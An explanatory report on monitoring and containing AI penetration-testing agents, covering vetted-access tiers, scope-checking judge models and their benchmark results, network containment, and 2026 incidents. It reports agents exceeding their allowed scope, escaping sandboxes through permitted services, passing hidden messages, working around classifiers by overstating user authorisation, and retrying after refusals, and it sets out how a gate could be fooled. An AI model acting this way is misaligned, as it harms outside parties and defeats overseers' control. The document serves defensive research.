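Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a false-positive rate for sanctioned security work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, and it covers sessions of every kind. If one session in a hundred were a penetration test and the safeguards stopped every such test, that would add only one percentage point to the average.

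Anthropic's account of its own tests gives a better indication of how often legitimate sessions are flagged. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability evaluations Anthropic tried. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the two models performed almost identically on cyber tasks. All of those evaluations were sanctioned work, so the share of legitimate sessions flagged must be very high for offensive exercises of this kind.

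Reports conflict on how often Fable 5 refuses less offensive work. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected anything remotely connected with security, even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the filter. But Endor Labs, a software-security vendor, had no refusals in 200 security-related coding tasks. That result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1.5% on such tasks, and it doesn't cover exploits or scans. The individual complaints show that some harmless requests fail, but not how often.

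In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine coding. By September, it had reduced false positives on Fable 5.1 below the level at Fable 5's launch, though they were still more common than on Opus 5. Anthropic has not given figures for the increase or the reduction in false positives.

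### Vetted access

Supporters of these filters can reply that the false alarms matter only if the same filter applies to everyone. Both companies now relax it for customers whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response depends on the account's level of access, using a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in the web framework React. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built the tools for that attack and tested them on a local service.

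OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Trusted Access. According to OpenAI, the Blue tier is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, and the Red tier is for advanced security assessments. On its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red reduces refusals. Individuals can apply for Blue, while Red is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. Customers must turn on the reduced refusals, and some safeguards remain even then. OpenAI's policy allows them to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and only within the limits of that permission.

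Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

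For Red Team Access, organisations must also meet security requirements, including background checks, controls on outbound network traffic and logins that resist phishing. These make it harder for an outsider to steal or borrow a vetted account. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, although some are exempt. It prohibits certain actions in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Banning these actions by type is easier to justify because few sanctioned tests need them.

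Vetting has drawbacks. Anthropic warns that approved customers may still see legitimate work blocked, and that high demand is delaying Red Team Access applications beyond the intended two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the arrangement lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can still qualify, but needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

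### What vetting leaves open

The checks establish who the customer is and whether it does security work for a living, but they show much less about any particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its published list of evidence for established testing firms includes neither this confirmation nor a scope for the next engagement. A firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, and it needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Coalfire could presumably have passed such a check and still had the same dispute over its Iowa contract.

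Even thorough vetting of a customer would not show how the agent will behave. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during tests run by Anthropic and AISI, and no vetting programme would have rejected either organisation. Both had permission to use the model without its cyber filters, and the problem was the agent's conduct. Other organisations with vetted access are in a similar position. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its partners with access to Mythos 5 also run it without cyber safeguards and that it was still preparing safety practices for them.

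Relaxing the filter removes alarms about sanctioned work, but it also removes any alarms the filter would have raised when the agent left its scope. If a vetted firm's agent moved from the permitted web server to the payroll machine and guessed passwords there, the relaxed filter would miss it, because the firm's account would be genuine and password guessing would be a permitted technique.

An agent can also misstate what its user has allowed. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

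## The view that each action should be judged against the declared scope

An operator can give the monitor the client's instructions and have it compare every action with them, instead of flagging actions by type. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode have argued for this and measured how well it works. Anthropic adopted the same principle in August 2026, after its models had attacked outsiders. It now asks all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to give their monitors the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

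The client's request sets the boundary, so nobody can write all the rules beforehand. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell and colleagues at Dreadnode therefore treat overreach as a monitoring problem. They also expect operators to replace their agents with each new model, while a monitor that reads the request can stay in place.

### Yes-or-no questions about finished tests

In *PentestJudge* (2025), Caldwell and colleagues first tried the idea on three completed runs of their GPT-4.1 agent in the practice Windows network. They broke down the question of whether the agent had tested well, step by step, into statements that were clearly true or false of the run. For example, "The agent respects the scope document" became a set of statements, one of which was that the agent had left a particular machine alone. Other statements covered whether the agent reached its goals, how thorough it was and how much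 noise it made on the network. A judge model searched the record of tool calls to decide whether each statement was true, and the researchers compared its answers with those of human testers.

The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if both are high. The best judge overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83, and random answers scored 0.49. But on operational security, which includes stealth and avoiding side effects, Claude scored 0.50, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88.

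Some mistakes came from careless searching. In certain runs, the agent attacked an account named "vagrant" that was out of scope. Weaker judges looked at a handful of the hundred or more calls, did not see the name, and reported that the agent had obeyed the rule. Other mistakes came from the wording of the rules. One rule forbade "brute-forcing" credentials, by which the testers meant guessing passwords against a live login service. Some judges decided the agent had broken this rule by cracking password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. But an agent can crack a stolen hash on its own machine without touching the client's login service. The judges did better once the researchers spelled out what such rules meant.

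### A gate before each tool call

*ScopeJudge*, published in July 2026, has a judge review each tool call before it runs. This can stop an attack on the wrong account, which a judge of finished runs could only report. When the agent proposes a call, the software holds it while the judge reads it together with a general policy and some context. The judge answers "allow" or "deny" and gives a one-sentence reason. If the judge allows the call, the software runs it and adds the result to the record. If the judge denies it, the agent has to propose something else, or a person decides.

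The general policy is the same for every task. It tells the judge to allow only what the client's instruction authorises. The judge should also deny indirect violations, such as reusing someone else's credentials, but allow scouting of documented addresses unless the instruction prohibits it. The researchers compared five levels of context:

1. the general policy and the proposed call
2. the same, with the client's request
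3. the same, with the agent's earlier tool calls
4. the same, with summaries of what those calls returned
5. the full record, including the complete results and the agent's reasoning

The test material is 100 recorded runs by agents built on five models. Each task was designed so that the most direct route to the goal went outside the declared scope. The runs contain 4,897 tool calls, between 6 and 170 per run. Five professional penetration testers, all among the paper's authors, independently labelled every call, with access to everything that had happened up to that point. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls, or about 377, were scope violations.

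Eight judge models then gave a verdict on every call at each level of context. The table shows the results for the two judges that Caldwell and colleagues recommend.

| Judge | Context | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flag rate | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General policy only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | With the request | 0.403 | 0.788 | 0.533 | 15.1% | $1.38 |
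| GLM-5.2 | With earlier calls | 0.501 | 0.872 | 0.637 | 13.3% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | With summarised results | 0.507 | 0.863 | 0.639 | 13.0% | $4.81 |
| GLM-5.2 | Full record | 0.529 | 0.862 | 0.656 | 12.6% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General policy only | 0.545 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.2% | $6.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With the request | 0.386 | 0.942 | 0.547 | 18.8% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With earlier calls | 0.446 | 0.860 | 0.587 | 14.7% | $9.76 |
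| Claude Opus 4.8 | With summarised results | 0.445 | 0.855 | 0.585 | 14.7% | $16.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full record | 0.461 | 0.841 | 0.595 | 13.9% | $17.64 |

When the eight judges had only the general policy, their median recall was 0.005, so a typical judge missed 199 of every 200 violations. Once they could read the request, recall rose to between 0.60 and 0.94.

The contrast is partly a product of the design. Under the general policy, the judge's job is mostly to enforce the client's instruction, so a judge that has not seen the instruction has very little to enforce. A list of forbidden actions, like the detection rules that Sophos studied, would have caught more violations but also stopped many sanctioned actions. Even without the request, GPT-5.4-mini caught a quarter of the violations, and 59% of its flags were right, so some calls evidently look out of bounds by themselves. The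 experiment still shows that a policy that leaves the scope to the request is nearly useless to a monitor that cannot read the request.

For general use, Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, given the request and the earlier calls. It caught 87% of violations, and half of its flags were right. Random flags would have been right 7.7% of the time. Monitoring costs $3.22 per thousand calls, or about 16 cents for an average run of 49 calls. Where a single violation would be unacceptable, they recommend Opus 4.8, given only the request. It caught 94% of violations, and 39% of its flags were right. On these 4,897 calls, Opus caught about 26 more violations than GLM-5.2 and raised about 270 more flags.

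More context than that helped little. Going from the earlier calls to the full record raised GLM-5.2's F1 by less than 0.02 and nearly doubled the cost. For most judges, adding the earlier calls reduced recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of violations when it read only the request, but 43% when it also read the agent's earlier calls. The cause is unclear, though a long series of permitted steps may make the next one seem ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly reports that the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions got worse at handling overreach when it also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. *ScopeJudge* tested each combination of judge and context only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

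### Disagreement among the testers

The judges' scores depend on the testers' labels, and the testers often disagreed. All five gave the same label to 88.1% of the calls, but high agreement is expected because most calls are obviously harmless. Two people who each flagged a random 7.7% of calls would agree on 86% of them. Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group's agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The testers' kappa was 0.64, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

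The other 11.9%, about 583 calls, were contested. That is more than the 377 or so calls that the majority called violations.

Caldwell and colleagues also scored each tester against the majority of the other four. The testers' F1 scores averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. GLM-5.2's best score, 0.66, is well below that average but slightly above the lowest tester's score.

A monitor could in principle score above 0.78, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion and the monitor could predict it better than an individual tester does. But a higher score would be hard to interpret. If two of five testers think a call is out of scope and the monitor flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm, even though those two testers would have raised it too.

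*ScopeJudge* does not print any of the calls that divided its testers, but its helpdesk task suggests how a split could arise. In one version of the request, the client wrote that the review "is focused on read access to tickets visible to this account" and also asked whether the analyst's account could get a code out of a restricted ticket through normal access. Suppose the agent, logged in as the analyst, asks for hidden ticket 8105 by its number. A strict reader would call this a violation, because the ticket is not visible to the account. Another reader would allow it, because trying to open the ticket tests whether it is properly hidden. The task's designers permit the attempt to read the ticket and forbid only changes, such as reassigning it to the analyst.

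An earlier step in the same run is just as debatable. The agent requested tickets 1000 to 1015 one after another. The general policy allows scouting of documented addresses but counts "brute-force enumeration" as a violation, and these sixteen guesses could count as either.

In the earlier *PentestJudge* work, by contrast, Caldwell and colleagues found no disagreement between similarly skilled people who graded the same run. Their questions were much narrower, which suggests that vague wording causes a good part of the disagreement over scope. This evidence is weak, since there were only three runs and the experts had helped write the questions.

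### How often agents cross a written boundary

In September, *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used the same 30 tasks to measure the agents themselves. In every task, an agent can reach the flag only by violating the scope, so returning the flag proves a violation. The researchers ran eight models on each task under three conditions: no restrictions, an informally worded scope and a formal one.

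In the 1,440 runs with a scope, agents returned the flag 227 times. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 5 then read the remaining runs in full and found violations in another 331, bringing the total to 39%. In 46 of those 331, the agent had obtained the flag by forbidden means but never handed it in. The researchers often saw agents recognise that they had exceeded the scope and spend their remaining turns looking for a permitted route. A client who read only the final result would have thought these runs were unsuccessful tests.

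A model's skill at hacking did not predict whether it stayed within scope. Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks when it had no restrictions and stayed within scope in 70% of the restricted runs. Sonnet 4.6 solved 71% and stayed within scope in only 34%. Trinity-Large-Thinking stayed within scope most often, in 87% of runs, but could solve only 12% of the tasks, so it may often have failed to reach the boundary. These rates of staying within scope are close to a worst case, because the restricted runs offered no permitted way to succeed, whereas an ordinary penetration test usually does.

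The Sonnet 5 judge performed much better than the gates in *ScopeJudge*, but it had an easier job. It read the whole run after the fact, had a list of exactly what the task forbade, and needed to find only one violation. An expert who did not know the judge's verdicts checked 100 runs, confirming 36 of the 50 it had flagged and finding no violation in the 50 it had cleared. That result is still compatible with misses in up to about 6% of cleared runs. On the 100 runs from *ScopeJudge*, eight of the judge's nine false alarms were on runs where one or two of the five testers had also seen a violation. Ambiguity in the scope therefore seems to explain many of its apparent errors.

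The *ScopeBench* results also qualify the recommendation of Opus 4.8 as a trusted monitor. Opus 4.8 is a better hacker than Sonnet 4.6, one of the stronger agents whose calls it judged, so the monitor was not the weaker model in that pairing. Using GLM-5.2, which solved 54% of the tasks, as the monitor is a fairer test of trusted monitoring. These experiments did not test either monitor on an agent as capable as Mythos 5.

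### How to word a scope

Writing the scope in formal language does little by itself to prevent violations. Across the eight models in *ScopeBench*, the violation rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the informal wording than with the formal one (95% confidence interval: 5.0 points lower to 4.2 points higher). Opus 4.8's violation rate was 11 points higher with the informal wording, and Qwen3.6's was 8 points lower, but 30 tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure.

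The scope's content probably matters more. Anthropic now advises evaluators to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase each boundary as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because the instruction applies whether or not the connection works. The second sentence is a factual claim, and it was false in Anthropic's four incidents.

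Prohibitions have to cover methods as well as targets. AISI acknowledges that its prompt did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). It had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed this instruction, but AISI's later replays suggest that an explicit prohibition helps.

A scope also needs a rule for anything it doesn't mention. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, limits the agent to the declared web address and the paths under it "unless the prompt explicitly expands scope". It also requires the agent to treat everything the target returns as evidence and never as instructions. The security company Rapid7 has its agent report, but not probe, anything it finds outside the scope.

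For the web server and the payroll machine, a scope that follows this advice might read:

> Test only the web server at 192.0.2.17. You may scan its ports, try manufacturers' default passwords on its login services, and crack any password hashes you find on it. Do not guess other passwords. Do not create, change or delete files or accounts. Do not connect to 192.0.2.18 or any other machine, even to look for credentials. Do not use the internet or contact anyone. If you find a machine or service that these instructions do not mention, record it and leave it alone. If you cannot reach the web server, stop and report that.

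The last sentence is included because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another way to finish. For the same reason, Anthropic asks evaluators to check beforehand that an exercise can be solved.

The monitor can use a more detailed version of the scope. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each task that lists the forbidden systems, identities and operations, records the exceptions, and links each prohibition to its source clause in the agent's instructions. They hid the rubric from the agents because it explains why the task's flag is out of scope. In real work there is less need for secrecy, and giving the agent and monitor the same text avoids the risk that they follow different rules. The links are useful in either case, because a reviewer who receives an alert can see which of the client's words it is based on.

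### Vague and changing scopes

Real clients rarely write scopes this carefully. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* gives the example of a test that excludes web applications. The tester finds a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the flaw would let an attacker execute commands on the server. The flaw is in the server's software, but an attacker may reach it through a web application. Rereading the exclusion won't tell the tester or a monitor whether the flaw is in scope, so somebody has to ask the client.

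The same list of targets can also mean different things in different products. According to *AI Pentesting Scope*, the documentation for Escape's commercial testing service, the "Strict" setting limits the agent to addresses the client has listed, while the "Standard" setting also lets it test related systems, such as an interface that the listed website calls. A monitor that received only the list would lack the information to decide whether to flag a call to that interface.

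Scopes also change during a test, because the agent finds machines that nobody had listed. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes using a model to estimate the probability that each newly found machine is in scope. In the paper's illustration, which uses hypothetical numbers, the client permits every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com. The model gives a probability of 0.55 that this machine is in scope, and the software passes the decision to a person. This is a sensible way to treat doubtful cases, but it works only if the model gives intermediate probabilities to the machines that a person should check.

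Dreadnode's software includes a judge of this kind, called *AgentJudge*. The operator can start with a preset such as "reconnaissance only" and switch to a broader one partway through the session. For each type of action, the operator can allow it, deny it or require a person's approval. When the record grows too long for the judge to process, the software drops the oldest messages but always keeps the original request. However, a client's later correction could be among the dropped messages.

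The judge refuses when it is uncertain, and by default the agent's turn ends if the judge fails. The one exception is when the judge cannot log in to the service that runs its model. It then switches off for the rest of the session, and the agent's calls go ahead unchecked. An operator relying on the judge to protect a payroll machine would want to change this behavior.

A faulty or missing scope would mislead the judge as well as the agent. With AISI's faulty prompt, a judge would have blocked the intended solution, giving the agent even more reason to look elsewhere. In Anthropic's four incidents, a judge could have inferred from the named target that attacking other companies was wrong, but it might also have repeated Opus 4.7's mistake about the real company.

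### Misread consent and false requests

Even when a request is clear, the monitor has to work out how far the user's consent extends. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, much like GLM-5.2 in its recommended set-up. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the legitimate ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Both figures come from general work at Anthropic, where attacks are rare, so the low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the classifier would block legitimate penetration testing.

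In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program's code) has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's history. The same problem can arise in security work, where a client who orders a test of a login page has not obviously agreed to have the administrator's password reset.

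When one agent hands part of its work to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so a monitor of the second agent will see a task that looks authorised even if the user never asked for it. To catch this, Anthropic also checks the instruction when the first agent issues it, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

A lie by the human user is harder to handle, because attackers like those behind the 2025 espionage campaign could supply a detailed and convincing scope for every organisation they attacked. *ScopeJudge* does not measure misuse, because every request in it came from the researchers, who controlled the target systems.

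### Agents that work against the judge

*ScopeJudge* strongly tempted its agents to overreach but did not give them a goal of sabotage. Its judges assessed recordings afterward and could not block actions as they happened. The recall of 0.87 therefore applies only to out-of-scope actions by agents that were not trying to evade a monitor.

An agent that faces a live gate can try again after a refusal. If each new version of a forbidden call had an independent 13% chance of getting past a judge with a recall of 0.87, an agent that tried five versions would succeed about half the time. Claude Code stops an agent after three refusals in a row, but on the same assumption the agent would still succeed about a third of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A judge will often give similar calls the same answer, which helps the defender, but Dreadnode's software by default tells the agent why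 the judge refused, and the agent could use that to disguise its next attempt. An operator can set the software to end the agent's turn at the first refusal, but then every false alarm interrupts the agent's work.

The judge may also be open to manipulation. From the fourth level of context upwards, its input includes text from the target system, in summary or in full. Someone who controls a page on the web server could write on it that the client has added the payroll machine to the test. Caldwell and colleagues did not measure whether such text would change a verdict, and they say their results for the higher levels are an upper bound on what those levels can safely deliver. Withholding the target's output removes most of this risk, but the judge must still read the proposed call, which the agent wrote. The agent could include a comment in a shell command claiming that the client has approved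 it.

*ToolFence* (2026) offers a partial remedy by taking some decisions away from the model. It turns what the user has authorised into a list of permissions, each specifying the tool, the values the agent may pass to it and the number of uses. Ordinary code, which persuasive text cannot influence, allows calls that match the list, and a judge model handles the rest. Text from a tool's output cannot add a permission. For a penetration test, the list could include the address 192.0.2.17 and leave out 192.0.2.18. It would be much harder to list in advance every request to the helpdesk application that might change a ticket's owner, so the judge would still have to decide cases like ticket 8105.

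## The view that limits on reach should do most of the work

A written scope restrains an agent only if the agent obeys it or a monitor notices a violation. The operator can also build the scope into the network, so that the agent's machine has no route to anything out of scope. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this containment and contrasts it with supervising what an agent does. On this view, monitors are still useful, but the boundary should hold even when the agent misbehaves and every monitor misses it.

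### A question with a checkable answer

Suppose the operator puts a firewall, a filter on network traffic, between the agent and the client's machines, and it allows connections only to the web server at 192.0.2.17. The agent can scan a thousand ports on that server without raising an alarm. If it tries to connect to the payroll machine at 192.0.2.18, the firewall blocks the connection and records the attempt.

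With limits on reach, the operator can check whether traffic left the permitted set without working out whether the agent was scanning, guessing a password or opening a web page. Everyone who reads the log will get the same answer, and it should nearly always be no, so an alarm stands out. Checking whether an action is an attack tells the operator very little in a penetration test, because the answer is so often yes. The limits also hold whatever the agent believes, so an agent that has convinced itself that a real company is simulated still can't reach it.

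The alternative to limiting reach is to search for the bad actions among the sanctioned ones. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also reports that existing monitors flag most of the models' legitimate offensive actions. AISI's alert came from traffic leaving through Tor, not from a tool that had detected an attack.

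Containment also works in a case where a judge of scope would fail. In February 2026, as part of an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic found that Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. A judge comparing this action with the user's request would have found that they matched. Blocking outbound connections or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the transfer regardless of who had asked for it.

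An alarm at the boundary shows that the agent tried to cross it, but not why. An agent that follows a link from the client's site to Reddit triggers the same alarm as one that is stealing data. A reviewer still has to tell overreach from sabotage, though with far fewer alarms to examine. The user sets the boundary, as with a written scope, so it doesn't prevent the user from misusing the agent.

### What each measure would have stopped

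Writing for Sophos, McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that containment decided the outcome both at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's incidents. He points out that authorising a model to attack one target does not limit where else it goes. Anthropic likewise believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The table shows how the main measures relate to the incidents of 2026.

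| Measure | Incidents it would have prevented or made less likely | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, checked before each run | Anthropic's four; AISI's, because an agent could solve the exercise offline | Hugging Face, where the agents had no direct connection to begin with |
| A list of permitted destinations, enforced outside the agent | AISI's deceptive emails and the use of Tor | The malicious code on GitHub, if GitHub was on the list |
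| Credentials limited to one engagement | The first takeover of OpenAI's internal package service, in June | Passwords and tokens that agents found on the public internet |
| Fictional names checked against real ones | The attacks by Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model on a company that shared the target's name | The upload to PyPI |
| Confirmation that the task can be solved within its scope | The scan of 9,000 machines; some of AISI's runs; much of the Hugging Face activity | AISI's runs with correct instructions |

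For offline tests, Anthropic now asks evaluators to allow only the connection to the model and keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. Before the first run, evaluators should have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.

Such checks are needed because it is hard to tell afterwards which runs were online. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched, and Anthropic found no other incident of similar severity. A record of connections kept at the edge of each environment would have shown directly which runs were online.

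Checking names in advance can miss risks. Irregular says that it normally checks its fictional company names but that this review missed a little-known domain. It now recommends checking again before each run, since people register new domains all the time. In one run, an agent moved on to a different site with a similar name, which a check for exact matches would not have flagged. In the PyPI case, the package name in the exercise was dangerous because nobody owned it, so a check for existing owners would have passed it. The evaluator would have had to reserve the name or use a private registry.

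Limiting credentials would have slowed OpenAI's agents more than stopped them. Many of their workloads shared one login for Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents used that login in May to leave notes for one another, and in June they exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July, but within days agents were leaving messages in folder names instead. The credentials they later used against Hugging Face came from the public internet, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset.

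There is strong evidence for checking whether tasks can be solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard tasks, since participation on the board also rose with the amount of reasoning.

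However, a penetration tester cannot promise the agent that a solution exists. If the client's web server is well defended, as the client hopes, the agent has no permitted way in and needs to be able to stop and report failure. Anthropic found that the early version of Opus 4.6, which failed to abort its exercise when its target became unreachable, tried seven more times later in the run.

### Anthropic's live classifier

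In August 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to its cyber evaluations to detect attempts to cross the boundary. The classifier checks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape from it, and unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also added a version to its training environments, modified so that training does not encourage models to evade it.

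Ending the task matters because agents try again after a refusal. Anthropic tried Claude Code's auto mode, which refuses individual actions, on the PyPI case, and Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a similar action. Under the new classifier, the task ends at the first flagged attempt.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incident transcripts, but it doesn't say how many actions or runs it tested. It built the classifier after learning of three of the four incidents, so the incidents are a fairly easy test. It also gave no false-positive rate in August or September and does not appear to have published one since, though the rate is probably well below that of its cyber classifiers.

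The false-positive rate would need to be very low. If the classifier wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would end about 87% of legitimate runs the length of Opus 4.7's, which took about 2,070 actions. For nine in ten such runs to finish, it could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 20,000.

The three things it looks for also differ in how easy they are to check. Whether the agent has reached the internet is a matter of fact, but deciding whether it is probing "aggressively" takes judgement, because it may use the same commands to scan its target and the boundaries of its sandbox.

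Such a monitor will have more real attempts to catch with some models than with others. Anthropic built simulated programming, data and operations tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Ways out through permitted services

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence against relying on a single boundary. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they were allowed to reach Artifactory. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory.

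Data can also leak through a service that has no flaw. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a sealed virtual machine that may contact Anthropic's own servers. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the traffic through because the address was permitted. Anthropic concluded that each entry on a list of permitted addresses is a "capability grant", because it permits everything that can be done at that address. It then added a program that checks each request and passes only those carrying the session's own credentials.

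AISI had the same difficulty with GitHub. A filter that lets agents download tools but stops them submitting malicious code would have to block account creation and pull requests, which cannot be done based on the address alone.

In a client's network, an agent can use a machine it is permitted to attack to reach one that is off limits. Once the agent has broken into the web server, it can send commands there and have the web server contact the payroll machine. The firewall in front of the agent registers only a permitted connection to the web server at 192.0.2.17. Blocking the connection to the payroll machine requires another firewall between the client's own machines, and the test is often meant to find out whether the client has a working one.

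OpenAI has responded by barring high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service. The only exception is a cached service for workflows that need it. OpenAI now enforces this separately around the sandbox and around the wider cluster, so that a flaw in one layer does not compromise the other.

An accurate alert is of little use if the people who receive it dismiss it. On 27 June, OpenAI's security tools flagged a sweep of ports inside its research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Eleven days later, agents in these evaluations reached the public internet. The responders knew that the agents were meant to be hacking, which probably made the sweep look less alarming. The incident is a good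 argument for ending a run automatically when an agent crosses the boundary.

### Live networks and tests that need the internet

A sealed laboratory is better suited to testing models than to testing clients' systems. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI built more elaborate practice networks because ordinary capture-the-flag exercises lack the realism, complexity and defensive monitoring of real networks. A client who wants to know whether its own systems are secure has even less use for an imitation, because a copy would omit the forgotten machines and mistaken settings that the test is meant to find.

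Some model tests need the internet too. Irregular argues that an offline test can understate what a model could do for real attackers, because they use the internet. Even so, Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Semafor. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe testing, but a critic quoted by The Record objects that the company's account of the incidents gives no dates, names no one responsible for the fixes and includes nothing an outsider could verify. When a test of one of its unreleased models needs a connection, Anthropic will first work out with the evaluator whether the two of them can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

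AISI still allows internet access, but staff must now justify it each time. It is giving its practice networks the fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already had. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. AISI admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

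Commercial products apply destination lists to clients' real applications. In *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design*, Shah describes one vendor's agents, which can contact only the domains that the customer has listed. The product blocks everything else at the network level. The controls cover web traffic and DNS, the system that looks up the addresses behind domain names, which attackers can use to smuggle out data. Each agent runs in its own sandbox, without access to Aikido's internal systems. Before a test, the product checks that the agent can log in and reach its target, and warns the customer if the target looks like a live system. Aikido expects customers to test staging copies, and a live system is out of scope unless the customer explicitly adds it. Shah reports one case in which an agent followed an application's behaviour towards live infrastructure, and the network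 block stopped it and recorded the attempt.

Aikido's documentation also describes a "soft boundary". An agent may have to log in through a portal that the client does not want attacked. The network must then let the agent reach the portal, and the only safeguard is an instruction not to attack it.

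## Whether the agent's stated reasoning helps the monitor or misleads it

A firewall cannot help when the agent is allowed to use a system but not to attack it, as with the login portal. The monitor then has to judge commands that can look the same whether or not the client allowed them. The agent's chain of thought may be the best evidence of its purpose. If an agent writes that the web server is too well defended and that it will try the portal's administrator password instead, a reviewer learns something the traffic would not show. But the agent under suspicion wrote that text, so it may be misleading.

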